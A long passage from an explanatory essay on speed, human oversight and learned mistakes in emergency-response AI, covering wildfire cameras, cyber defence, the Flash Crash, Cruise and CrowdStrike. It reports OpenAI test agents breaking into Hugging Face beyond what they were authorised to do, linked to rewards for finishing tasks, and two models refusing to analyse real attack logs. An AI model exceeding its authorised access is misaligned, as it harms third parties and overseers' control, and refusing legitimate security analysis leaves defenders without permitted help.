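5. Does this drone image show a destroyed building or an undamaged one?

The software drew the material for each question at random from a stock of examples, so the five questions didn't follow a single disaster. Respondents didn't have to decide where to send a boat or whether to evacuate a street. They could ask for more data, but on the system's side that request replaced the current example with a new one instead of adding detail about the same situation, which is what a real commander would want.

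The people and the system also received different information. The people saw the posts and pictures, while the system received scores from image and text classifiers that estimated how likely each answer was. The researchers had trained these classifiers on thousands of examples from the same collections. Dcruz and colleagues say they withheld the scores from the people to imitate real conditions, in which disaster managers often lack such tools. That is a fair reason, but it means the experiment compared untrained people with a system that used trained classifiers.

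An answer counted as correct if it matched the label in the collection. Members of the public had supplied many of the labels for the posts, and the paper describes these as noisy. The researchers then merged categories, counting minor damage as "major damage" in satellite images but as undamaged in drone images. A classifier can learn such a convention from thousands of examples, but a person who has survived a flood may reasonably call a building with a few missing tiles undamaged and be marked wrong. The participants had a short tutorial first, which may have helped.

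Much of the gain had little to do with the paper's proposed decision-making method. A simple program that always picked the classifiers' highest-scoring answer was right 82% of the time, so the new method added 6 percentage points. The classifier for satellite images was almost perfect, but the one for drone images found only 47% of the destroyed buildings. Some of the reported scores are also hard to reconcile. According to the paper, the system earned the maximum of 5 points in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios, but its average score was 1.4.

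The study supports the conclusion that a trained classifier can match a given set of labels for disaster images more closely than people who have just learned the task. That could save a relief agency a lot of sorting. The study is not evidence that a machine is better informed than an experienced disaster manager, because no group of experienced managers took part under comparable conditions and no one made the decisions a manager makes.

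### What no written record supplies

In Boston, people collected the model's case data. Even at triage, where o1 had its clearest lead, a nurse had already looked at each patient, asked questions, measured a pulse and decided what to write down. The result may be weak evidence of how a machine would perform if it had to deal with a frightened person directly.

*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from UCSF CODEX, a centre for improving diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a study of a language model that gave diagnoses and triage advice. The model was accurate when it worked alone, but much less accurate when real users supplied the information. Its general knowledge was the same in both tests, but the information it received about each case was worse in the second. Some users left out important details or misread the answer. The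 model also sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or answered similar symptoms inconsistently.

Some information never reaches a record, such as the heat and quiet that alarmed Klein's lieutenant, or the retired engineer's knowledge of the drains. Omissions from a record can also be ambiguous. If a report on a leak does not mention a smell, there may have been no smell, or the caller may have had a cold and missed it.

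A caller's voice shows how much a missing cue can matter. Suppose that 2% of callers who describe their symptoms as mild are in real danger. Suppose also that 60% of those in danger sound breathless, but only 6% of the others do. For a breathless caller:

odds of danger = (2% × 60%) : (98% × 6%) = about 1 : 5

In an invented example, hearing that a caller is breathless raises the chance of danger from 2% to about 17%. If the service sends an ambulance whenever the chance is above 10%, a dispatcher who hears the call will send one, but a machine that reads an accurate transcript of the same words will not. Breathlessness can also have a harmless cause, such as running upstairs.

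Sensors and audio analysis, as in the smartwatch and the Copenhagen call system, now supply some of the missing information. A gas detector can pick up gases that people cannot smell. But each system detects only cues that someone chose in advance, so a methane detector will not react to chlorine.

General models that accept sound and pictures could cover more cues. Brodeur and colleagues cite research suggesting that current models reason less well about such inputs than about text, and they tested both people and machines only on text. They see promise in "ambient scribes", programs that record and summarise a consultation, because these could capture material for testing both on sound as well. However, a scribe that produces only a written summary loses the tone of voice.

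A machine can also ask questions such as "Can you smell anything?" This takes a few seconds, and the answer may help more than adding chemistry textbooks to the training data. But someone must be there, awake and able to answer, and asking uses some of the time available to respond.

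## Whether a faster response gives a better outcome

Asking a caller whether they can smell gas takes a few seconds, and how much that delay matters depends on the emergency. A delay of about 20 seconds in recognising a cardiac arrest over the telephone could be fatal, but the river town had no use for the 76 minutes that a machine saved. A machine also saves time only on the steps it performs, so a camera that detects smoke an hour early does not shorten the fire engine's drive.

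### Wildfires that a camera notices first

Machines speed up wildfire detection, but people still decide how to respond. Infobae's *California utiliza inteligencia artificial y cientos de cámaras para detectar los incendios* (2026) describes ALERTCalifornia, a network of about 1,300 cameras run by the University of California San Diego. Each site has two cameras, one that turns a full circle every two minutes and one that emergency staff can aim. Since 2023, software has searched the images for smoke and alerted a command centre when it finds some. People there check whether the images show a wildfire, a farmer burning waste or fog, and then decide how many crews to send.

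At 5:19 a.m. on 11 September 2023, the software raised an alert about a fire near Grass Valley. According to Ya Libnan's *While families sleep, AI helps firefighters spot the first signs of danger* (2026), the first 911 call came 42 minutes later, when firefighters were already there. The fire burned less than a quarter of an acre.

Several counts show how often this happens:

| Period | Fires the cameras detected | Detected before the first 911 call |
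|---|---|---|
| First two months, 2023 | not given | 77 |
| First season | more than 1,200 | more than 30% |
| 2024 | 1,668 | 636 (38%) |
| 2025 | not given | 915 |

The earliest figure comes from the Los Angeles Times (2023), which reported 128 alerts that came before any call. The state fire agency, CAL FIRE, confirmed 77 of them as fires. Ya Libnan gives ALERTCalifornia's count for the first season. Rogers's *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires* gives the 2024 numbers, and KBIA's *AI is watching for wildfire across the drought-stricken West* (2026) gives the 2025 number, which came from a CAL FIRE official.

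Infobae, citing the New York Times, reports that the software has been first to identify 51% of California's fires since 2023. That is hard to reconcile with 38% in 2024, unless the share has since risen far above half or the two figures count different fires. SecurityInfoWatch reports that the network supported the response to about 3,600 fires in 2025. If the 915 belong to that total, the share is only a quarter. But the network also helps with fires that people noticed first, and Cal OES, the state's emergency office, describes a similar figure of "over 900" as covering state lands only. The cameras evidently detect hundreds of fires a year before anyone phones them in, but the share is uncertain.

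A count of this kind also gives a one-minute lead the same weight as a 42-minute lead. The average lead is more useful. In the Los Angeles Times' *Wildfire-prone states are using AI for early detection* (2026), a meteorologist at Arizona Public Service, an electricity company with its own cameras, says the technology notifies the company about 45 minutes before the first 911 call, on average. Human review would use little of a lead that long. Pano AI, which sells such cameras, has a person check every alert, after early versions of its system flagged a snow blower as smoke. If a check took two minutes, 43 of the 45 minutes would remain.

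### From earlier alerts to smaller fires

None of these figures measures burned area or lives saved. A simple model suggests how much an early alert could matter. Suppose a fire spreads outwards in every direction at 2 metres a minute, so that:

burned area = π × (speed of spread × time)²

Suppose also that a crew arrives 25 minutes after the alert. If a camera raises the alert when the fire is 5 minutes old, the crew finds about 1.1 hectares burned and 380 metres of burning edge. If the alert comes 42 minutes later, the crew finds 6.5 hectares and 900 metres of edge. If the crew can put out 20 metres of edge a minute while the fire adds about 13, the crew would need roughly 50 minutes in the first case and two hours in the second.

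If wind drives the fire at 20 metres a minute, its edge grows by more than 120 metres a minute, and the same crew can never catch up, even with the early alert. The Los Angeles Times notes that the cameras were of little use in the hurricane-force winds that spread the city's fires in January 2025, and that people in crowded areas tend to spot and report fires quickly anyway. Early alerts should therefore help most with remote fires in mild weather, many of which start at night when nobody is looking.

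The effect of camera detection is hard to measure because fires that a camera detects first differ in place, hour and weather from fires that a passer-by reports. A difference in their final sizes could be due to a cool night rather than the camera. National totals don't isolate the effect either. *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires* (Tracy, 2026) reports that by early August 2026 the United States had seen more fires and more burned land than by the same date in any of the previous ten years, but drought could explain that even if every camera helped. A fairer test would install cameras in randomly chosen districts first and compare burned area and deaths there with those in districts still waiting for cameras. For a single fire such as Grass Valley, as Ya Libnan concedes, nobody can know what would have happened without the alert.

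Another tool speeds up warnings to residents. Watch Duty, a non-profit app, relies on volunteers who each listen to up to 20 fire service radio channels. Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) describes software that transcribes about 400 channels and flags a possible new fire in under 30 seconds. In July 2026 the software picked out the first dispatch message for the Railroad Fire, which had started at night in Washington state. Volunteers verified the fire and sent an alert that sounds even on silenced phones.

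Somebody had already called 911 by then, so the software sped up the public warning, not the discovery of the fire. Google credits the alert with helping residents leave before the flames reached their homes, but does not say how long the volunteers took or when people left. It also reports that the software gets 22% of words wrong on poor-quality radio, down from 38%. One of those words could be a street name, which is a good reason for a volunteer to check before alerting the public.

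### The dispute over computer security

Unlike a fire, attackers on a computer network can adapt to the speed of the response. Some security executives conclude that human approval has become a weakness. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports a discussion at the RSAC conference in March 2026, where Francis deSouza of Google Cloud called a human in the loop "just too slow" against an attack by AI agents. Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of security, argued that keeping a human in the loop would not work at scale in the long term. PayPal's head of security said his company had already dropped human-led defence in some cases where it was highly confident in the machine.

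The fullest version of the argument is an opinion essay that The Cipher Brief, a security publication, ran in May 2026:

1. AI can reduce the time for noticing and analysing an attack to almost nothing.
2. If a person still has to decide, the whole response can go no faster than that person.
3. An attacker who leaves every decision to machines has no such limit.
4. Where the attacker's speed decides the contest, human review therefore loses it.

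The essay limits this to one class of decisions and would leave most others to people. Its evidence is the Zero Day Clock, which a group of security researchers uses to track the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The researchers project that it will reach a minute by 2028.

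Marcus Hutchins argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that the defences which stop even the fastest cyberattacks are well known and do not require AI. Hutchins is the researcher who stopped WannaCry, a program that spread by itself through computers around the world in 2017 and locked their files. He argues that automated attacks have been normal for decades. In 2003, a program called SQL Slammer doubled the number of infected computers every 8.5 seconds and reached nearly every vulnerable one within 10 minutes. He says language models are slow by comparison.

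Slammer's growth shows what a minute of human approval would cost:

growth in 60 seconds = 2^(60 / 8.5) = about 133 times

No person could keep up with that, as DeSouza says, but the same was true 23 years ago, and a fixed rule that blocked Slammer's traffic would have worked in time without any learning or reasoning. Organisations could also have removed the need for a fast response by installing Microsoft's fixes for the flaws, which were released six months before Slammer appeared and about two months before WannaCry did.

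The Zero Day Clock matters for this kind of prevention because if attackers use a flaw within a day of its disclosure, defenders no longer have months to install the repair, and a week of human review could leave them exposed. Hutchins's argument is stronger for precautions that do not depend on knowing the flaw, such as keeping office computers from connecting directly to one another. These limit the spread of an attack no matter how much time defenders have.

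Many of the people warning about speed work for companies that sell security products. DeSouza is president of security products at Google Cloud. Joe Slowik, who told a London conference in June that human-only defence is "doomed to fail", works for Dataminr, which sells AI-based alerts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that even he expects people to go on making decisions with AI's help. Hutchins accuses the industry of exaggerating AI attacks for profit, citing "the first AI-powered ransomware", which turned out to be a university research project. But commercial interest doesn't explain everyone's position. Vodafone and PayPal buy defences, and Erez Yalon, one of the doubters at RSAC, works for a security company. He told IT Brew that many organisations lack the basic security practices they would need before removing people.

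### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates give a rough measure of how long people took to learn what had happened:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 or 11 July | The intrusion begins |
| 13 July | It ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it without knowing who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
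| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face, dates the start of the attack to 9 July, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates it to 11 July. The time of detection is less clear. Tom's Hardware, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which points to detection on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week". In its August technical report, OpenAI gave 20 July as the day it discovered its own part, 9 to 11 days after the attack started.

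A quicker approval step would have saved OpenAI almost none of that time, because people cannot approve a response to an event they have not noticed. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company's report found that the behaviour behind the intrusion had emerged more than two months earlier. This favours Hutchins's emphasis on prevention, because two months was enough time for people to investigate and change the agents' working conditions.

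Hugging Face's account of the incident gives advocates of AI defence some support. The company says it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. It counted 17,600 actions by the attacking agents, most of which failed. It said in Fortune that such agents try more routes, replace failed ones faster and leave more evidence to interpret, which suggests that old rules may not be enough. Two of Anthropic's models refused to analyse the records because they contained real attack commands, so the company used a Chinese model without that restriction. AI helped here mainly by shortening the diagnosis, and a company can use it that way while its staff still decide how to respond.

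### The five-second pause in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, an episode known as the Flash Crash. The regulators of the US stock and futures markets, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint staff report that September. It gives this sequence:

1. At 2:32 p.m. an investment fund began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
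2. Trading firms' computers bought many of the contracts and rapidly sold them on to one another. This raised the number traded, so the fund's program sold faster.
3. Buyers became scarce. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the price fell by more than 5%.
4. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds.
5. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

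The fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Its program kept selling until 2:51, while the price was rising, so the sale alone cannot explain the fall. The selling did the most damage when few traders were willing to buy, and the pause gave buyers a chance to return. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), explains that traders used the five-second pause to enter, change or cancel orders.

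CME designed the pause and so has reason to praise it, and one recovery doesn't prove that the price would have kept falling without the pause. The pause also covered only one market. Many individual shares kept falling after it, and some briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, but few other emergencies allow such a remedy.

A fixed rule triggered the exchange's pause within a second, without anyone deciding to slow down. The pause lasted five seconds, which is too short for a person to understand a crash. *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, also from FOW, reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news were moving the market. Longer pauses can cause other problems. China introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016 and suspended them after four trading days, because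 the prospect of a halt seemed to make investors rush to sell before it came.

A pause could help in the 2010 flash crash because much of the harm came from the trading itself. The price stopped falling when the computers stopped trading. But a fire keeps burning while firefighters deliberate, and an intruder keeps copying files unless the pause also cuts off the intruder's access.

### Fast information that is half right

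After a hurricane, emergency managers need to know which buildings and roads are damaged, and they can have a rough answer soon or a more accurate one later. Thomas Manzini of Texas A&M University, who builds software that assesses damage from drone pictures, asked managers in Florida about this choice while discussing imagined disasters with them. Data-Smart City Solutions' *How AI Helps Cities Manage Disaster Response Data* reports that the managers were open to working with 50% accuracy if they had the information within a day.

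How useful 50% accuracy is depends on what the software has to get right. If the question is whether a building is damaged, 50% is no better than tossing a coin. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) describes a drone exercise in which people examining the pictures found damage to only 31 of 320 buildings. A program that called every building undamaged would have been 90% accurate but useless, because it would have missed all 31. But if a manager has to pick the worst-hit of ten districts, a map that is right half the time is five times as likely to be right as a guess.

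Suppose people are trapped in one of those ten districts, and the manager has one rescue team. On the first day 40 of them are still alive. By the third day, a full survey will identify the district with 95% certainty, but only 12 will be alive:

- Using the rough map saves 50% × 40 = 20 people on average.
- Waiting for the survey saves 95% × 12 = about 11.

Waiting is better only if the gain in accuracy outweighs what the delay costs:

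later accuracy / earlier accuracy > people alive earlier / people alive later

Here the left side is 1.9 and the right side is 3.3, so the manager should not wait. If 30 people would still be alive on the third day, the right side would fall to 1.3 and the manager should wait. Sending a team is reversible, so the manager can also send it at once and move it when the survey arrives. Waiting does almost no harm when the decision is which houses to demolish, and acting on a map that is half wrong would be indefensible.

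The Florida finding is about what managers say they would accept, so it cannot show that early, inaccurate maps save lives, but it is consistent with their behaviour in training. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025) reports that 91 practitioners took a course on the software and showed little interest in its accuracy, but wanted to know whether its output would fit the way they already worked. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, 9 expected to use it in the next hurricane season and 11 said "maybe".

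Software can sometimes be both fast and accurate. After the 2023 fire in Lahaina, Hawaii, Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab received satellite pictures at 9 a.m. and delivered a damage map by 1 p.m. According to *HASTE* (2026), the map was about 97% accurate. In five Florida missions of the drone exercise, the computing alone took between 139 and 341 seconds, and the longest run covered 149 buildings and nearly 23 kilometres of road. But someone still has to fly the drone and transfer the pictures. Manzini says one team may produce 350 gigabytes, and that during Hurricane Ian his group's data quickly overwhelmed its satellite internet connection. Halving the computing time would save between one and three minutes of a delay that may last hours.

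### A test for the limiting step

A planner can find out what limits the response to an emergency by writing down how long each step takes, setting one step at a time to zero and checking whether the total then fits the time budget. The numbers below are invented, except those for the river town, which come from the earlier example. All times are in minutes.

| | Detect | Diagnose and decide | Arrive and act | Total | Time budget |
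|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote fire at night | 45 | 5 | 25 | 75 | 40 |
| Suburban fire in a gale | 2 | 3 | 12 | 17 | 8 |
| Fast-spreading computer attack | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.2 | 1 |
| River town | 10 | 70 | 150 | 230 | 360 |

Detection limits the response to the remote fire. Eliminating the 45-minute detection delay would cut the total to 30 minutes and the crew would arrive in time, whereas an instant decision would still leave 70 minutes. For the suburban fire, only the arrival time matters, so the fire service would do better to station engines nearby on windy days than to buy cameras. The decision limits the response to the computer attack, and deSouza's complaint about human approval is justified in that case. The response in the river town is already in time, so no step limits it.

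No step takes zero time, so the planner should then enter the time a machine could achieve. A camera that detects the remote fire in 3 minutes brings the total to 33 minutes, which is enough. If shortening one step isn't enough, the planner has to shorten several or prevent the emergency. Steps can also overlap. For example, a dispatcher can send an engine before anyone has verified the smoke and recall it if the smoke is fog, so that a person still does the check but it adds no time to the total.

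The time each step takes should come from records of real incidents, since people tend to blame delays on the step they noticed most. Different steps caused the delay in OpenAI's two incidents. In July, the company took more than a week to discover its own part in the incident. In September, when another of its models reached a public chatbot, stopping the training run took far longer than raising the alert, so better detection would have saved little time.

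Once the slowest step in a response has been sped up, another step becomes the limit. After the camera has cut detection of the remote fire to 3 minutes, the crew's journey and work take up 25 of the remaining 33 minutes. A Pano AI camera costs about $50,000 a year, according to the Los Angeles Times. A district whose cameras already cover the hills may save more time by spending that money on a crew stationed closer to the hills.

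## What mistakes a machine learns and how they spread

Responding faster doesn't help if the response is wrong. A *learned mistake* is a wrong response that a system has acquired from its training data or training goal. It differs from a hardware fault, such as a dead sensor, and from a coding error, because the system is working as its developers trained it to. Learned mistakes have at least four sources: errors that most people make, records that show the result of only one action, too few examples of extreme events, and a training goal that rewards something other than safety.

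### Copying people's common errors

A system that learns by imitating people can sometimes do better than the people it copies, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence*. They trained chess programs on games from a public website, limiting each program to games by players below a certain rating. Two programs, trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300, reached a rating of about 1500. A third, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, which the researchers link to less varied data.

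The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a program favours its most probable output. At the ordinary setting, a program plays each move about as often as people did, including mistakes. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an imitator cannot beat the best person it copies. When the temperature is near zero, the program almost always plays the most common move. This works like a majority vote, filtering out blunders that few players made.

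A majority vote also keeps any error that most people make. Suppose a fire service's records cover two kinds of leak, and hosing down the liquid is the wrong response to both. The percentages in this example are invented.

| | Crews that used the hose | Machine that picks the most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical that reacts with water | 60% | Wrong every time |
| Petrol | 20% | Right every time |

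If the two leaks are equally common, the crews are wrong 40% of the time and the machine 50%. If petrol leaks are three times as common, the crews are wrong 30% of the time and the machine 25%. The machine is then better on average, but it still wrongly hoses down every leak of the reactive chemical, which 40% of the crews would have handled correctly.

An error wins the vote only if enough people make the same one. If the 60% had split evenly between three different wrong responses, each would have had 20%, and the correct response would have won with 40%. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using invented facts and simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts but made different errors, a model trained on all of them answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. They add that real non-experts often share misconceptions,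 which a vote may not remove.

A model can also do well if people write mostly about what they know, because most of its training data on each topic then come from people who understand it. It is reasonable to hope for this in law or cryptography, but less so in emergencies, where the record comes from whoever was on duty. A model trained on firefighters' past decisions would probably have recommended the same routine attack the crews made at West, Texas.

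Grist, an American environmental news outlet, reports that emergency managers often leave information out of their alerts because they assume the public knows it. One New Mexico county's flood alert told people to evacuate without saying where the flooding was or who should leave. A model that only imitated past alerts could learn to make the same omissions. The company EM1 instead trained its model on research by Jeannette Sutton, who studies what makes alerts work, and the model's version of the county's alert had a space for each missing fact. EM1's executives say the model already writes better alerts than almost any emergency manager, but none of the company's customers yet uses it to automate extreme weather warnings.

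### Records that show only one action

Even a perfect record of what people did does not show what would have happened if they had acted differently. The best-known example comes from a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and colleagues on predicting deaths from pneumonia. In an earlier project, a system trained on hospital records had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died.

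Invented numbers show how a correct prediction becomes a dangerous recommendation:

| Patients | Die with ordinary care | Die with intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with asthma | 25 (not in the records) | 5 |
| 100 without asthma | 10 | not in the records |

The system's data include 5 deaths among the patients with asthma and 10 among the others. It correctly predicts that the next 100 patients with asthma will do better than the others if doctors keep treating them as before. But if a hospital used the prediction to decide who can go home, it would withdraw the treatment that kept deaths at 5, and about 20 more patients would die.

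The project's researchers noticed the error because one of their methods produced rules that people could read. They decided against a more accurate neural network, whose workings they could not inspect, because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it. Testing the network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the error, because the asthma patients there had also received intensive care.

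When people respond well to a danger, a model trained on the results can mistake the danger for a harmless condition. If a town evacuates whenever the river passes five metres, its records will show few deaths above that level, and a model could conclude that such floods are harmless. To correct the error, developers need either to know why few people died or to have data on cases in which people acted differently. A hospital can sometimes collect such data through a randomised trial of two treatments, but no town will leave residents in the path of a flood for comparison.

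### Too few extreme events

Most training methods reduce the average error over all examples, so rare events have little influence on what the model learns. If 1 day in 1,000 brings an extreme storm, a model that is wrong on those days and right on all others is still 99.9% accurate.

A team led by Qiang Sun and Pedram Hassanzadeh of the University of Chicago tested the effect on weather forecasting in 2025. They trained one version of an AI weather model on records from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same records without the strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5). They then tested both on category 5 cyclones from later years. The two versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not generalize from weaker storms to forecast the category 5 storms accurately.

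When the team removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data, the model kept some of its skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Such learning could help with emergencies that are rare in any one place but common worldwide. For example, a fire service in Norway could benefit from a model trained on data from fires in California. The result is less reassuring about events that have never happened anywhere.

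Models can sometimes handle a new situation by combining familiar parts. Abreu and colleagues set questions that required two facts, each known to a different simulated expert, so no single expert could answer them. They argue that a model can learn to combine such facts if doing so is simpler than memorising every answer. In the tanker example, this would mean linking the chemist's knowledge of the gas to the engineer's knowledge of the drain. This is one of the better arguments for a machine responder. The experiments show that such a combination is possible, but they used a small, old language model and fictional facts written in a few standard sentences, so they don't show whether a current model would manage it at the roadside.

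Evidence from real use still comes mostly from single incidents. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, for instance, many of Waymo's driverless taxis came to a halt at dark traffic lights.

### Rewarding a stand-in for safety

Developers cannot train a system directly on "keep people safe", so they choose something measurable that usually accompanies safety. Suppose an ambulance service trains a dispatch program to maximise the share of ambulances that arrive within eight minutes. One ambulance is free and two calls come in: a sprained ankle five minutes away and a cardiac arrest nine minutes away. Only the trip to the sprained ankle would meet the target, so the program learns to send the ambulance there. More training would make it do so more consistently.

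A program widely used in American hospitals made a mistake of this kind. It selected patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that hospitals had been spending less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from about 18% to 47%. The program predicted cost well, so testing the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the problem.

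The stand-in used to train general language models is often whether people like the answer or whether the model finishes the task. In October 2026 Grist reported that a county emergency manager had published a chatbot's graphic of the winds that Hurricane Isaias might bring to the Alabama coast. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, said the chatbot had done what the manager wanted, but the graphic was meteorologically wrong. A system trained to satisfy the person asking could be expected to make this kind of mistake, although the chatbot may simply have lacked enough information about hurricanes. A reward for finishing tasks may also help explain why some of OpenAI's agents went beyond what they were authorised to do.

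### The Cruise robotaxi accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human-driven Nissan struck her and threw her in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. It hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Times are in seconds before or after the taxi hit the woman:

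| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She enters the crossing and walks through the taxi's lane. The taxi speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because it predicts that she will be out of the way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −2.0 | The taxi stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The taxi commands braking and steering |
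| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car misread the collision because of a perception failure. The woman was so close that the car's body partly blocked the view of its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as a person's.

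Pulling over was a programmed response. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between stopping and pulling over partly by where the impact had occurred. Cruise said in its summary of Exponent's findings that the car should have made an emergency stop, but pulled over because it had classified the collision as a side impact. An error in its map contributed, because the car did not recognise that it was already in the outermost lane. The rule worked as its designers intended, and it is sensible to pull out of traffic after a scrape along the door.

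It is less clear how much of this was a learned mistake. Koopman says machine learning produced the prediction of the woman's path, but does not say whether the collision classifier was trained or written by hand. Exponent reported no hardware or software failure, and Koopman concludes that engineers must look for functions that are inadequate as well as ones that break. The accident is therefore good evidence that a machine can do great harm by misreading a situation and then following a reasonable rule, but it is weaker evidence about learned mistakes.

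Cruise called the first impact unavoidable. Exponent found that braking as soon as the woman entered the lane would have avoided it, although no human driver could have reacted so fast. The dragging is easier to judge, because Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have realised the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

The car waited only about a twentieth of a second between stopping and moving again. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the manoeuvre was already under way. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for them to confirm it was safe to move could have prevented the dragging. The stationary taxi would have blocked a lane of traffic in the meantime, but that is minor compared with the injury. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 100 feet, according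 to the blogger Luu's notes on the law firm's report. It ended early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg and the software misinterpreted the difference in wheel speeds as a sensor fault.

### When every copy fails together

Cruise recalled 950 copies of the software and estimated that all of them had the defect. The 1,000 chemical plants in the earlier example ran the same kind of risk. The table shows how the spread of errors in that example differs between operators who err independently and copies that share one flaw.

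| | 1,000 people | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 5% each, independently | 2%, shared by all |
| Average number of errors | 50 | 20 |
| Usual result | 30 to 70 errors | No errors |
| Chance that all fail at once | 0.05^1000, effectively zero | 2% |

Whether the machine does less harm than the people depends on how well others can cope when it fails. Suppose rescue services can deal with 100 failures at once, and that a failure they cannot reach does ten times as much harm as one they can. The people's errors do 50 units of harm on average. The copies do:

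2% × (100 × 1 + 900 × 10) = 182 units

With these numbers, the more accurate responder does more than three times as much harm as the other. The two do equal harm when a failure that rescuers don't reach is about 2.7 times as harmful as one they do reach. If help would make no difference, the average is the right measure and the machine is better.

Using different models reduces the danger, but two are not enough. If half the sites use a second model with an independent 2% flaw, the average harm falls only from 182 units to about 164, because 500 simultaneous failures still overwhelm the rescuers. With ten independent models at 100 sites each, it falls to about 35, below the 50 for people. However, models from different companies may not be independent. If all ten had learned from the same fire service records, all ten would spray water on the chemical that reacts with it.

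People's mistakes aren't fully independent either. Firefighters who train from the same manual can all make the same error, so the first column of the table makes them look better than they are.

Identical copies fail at the same moment only if something triggers the flaw in all of them at once. Cruise's 950 cars shared a defect, but the circumstances that exposed it were so unusual that only one car met them. A chatbot that underestimates the urgency of a certain kind of asthma attack, as ChatGPT Health did, would harm patients one at a time, over months. The dangerous cases are those with a shared trigger, such as a regional power cut, a hurricane or a software update. Thapa and colleagues warn that seemingly independent organisations may rely on the same models, data and update channels, which exposes them to the same failure. They make a conceptual argument and do not measure how common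 such dependence is.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update crashed Windows computers around the world. It came from the security company CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software watches for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong:

1. In February 2024 the company added a new way of detecting attacks. Its definition had 21 fields, but the part of the program that supplied the data provided only 20 values.
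2. In testing and in the first updates that used it, the 21st field contained a wildcard, a symbol that matches anything. The program therefore never had to look for a 21st value.
3. One of the rules in the July update put a real condition in the 21st field.
4. The program tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

People had written the mismatch into the software, so it was not a learned mistake. CrowdStrike says that this kind of update is separate from Falcon's AI. But a learned mistake in a widely used program could spread the same way, with many copies receiving the same change within a short time.

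CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had affected 8.5 million devices by then, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were wide because many organisations that run critical services used Falcon. According to OPB's *Widespread technology outage disrupts flights and banking around the world* (2024), 911 lines went down in some US states, including Alaska and Ohio.

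Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, examined the outage's effect on American hospitals by checking whether their internet services responded. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, they classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most services recovered within six hours, but nearly 8% took more than two days. This method cannot show whether any patient was harmed.

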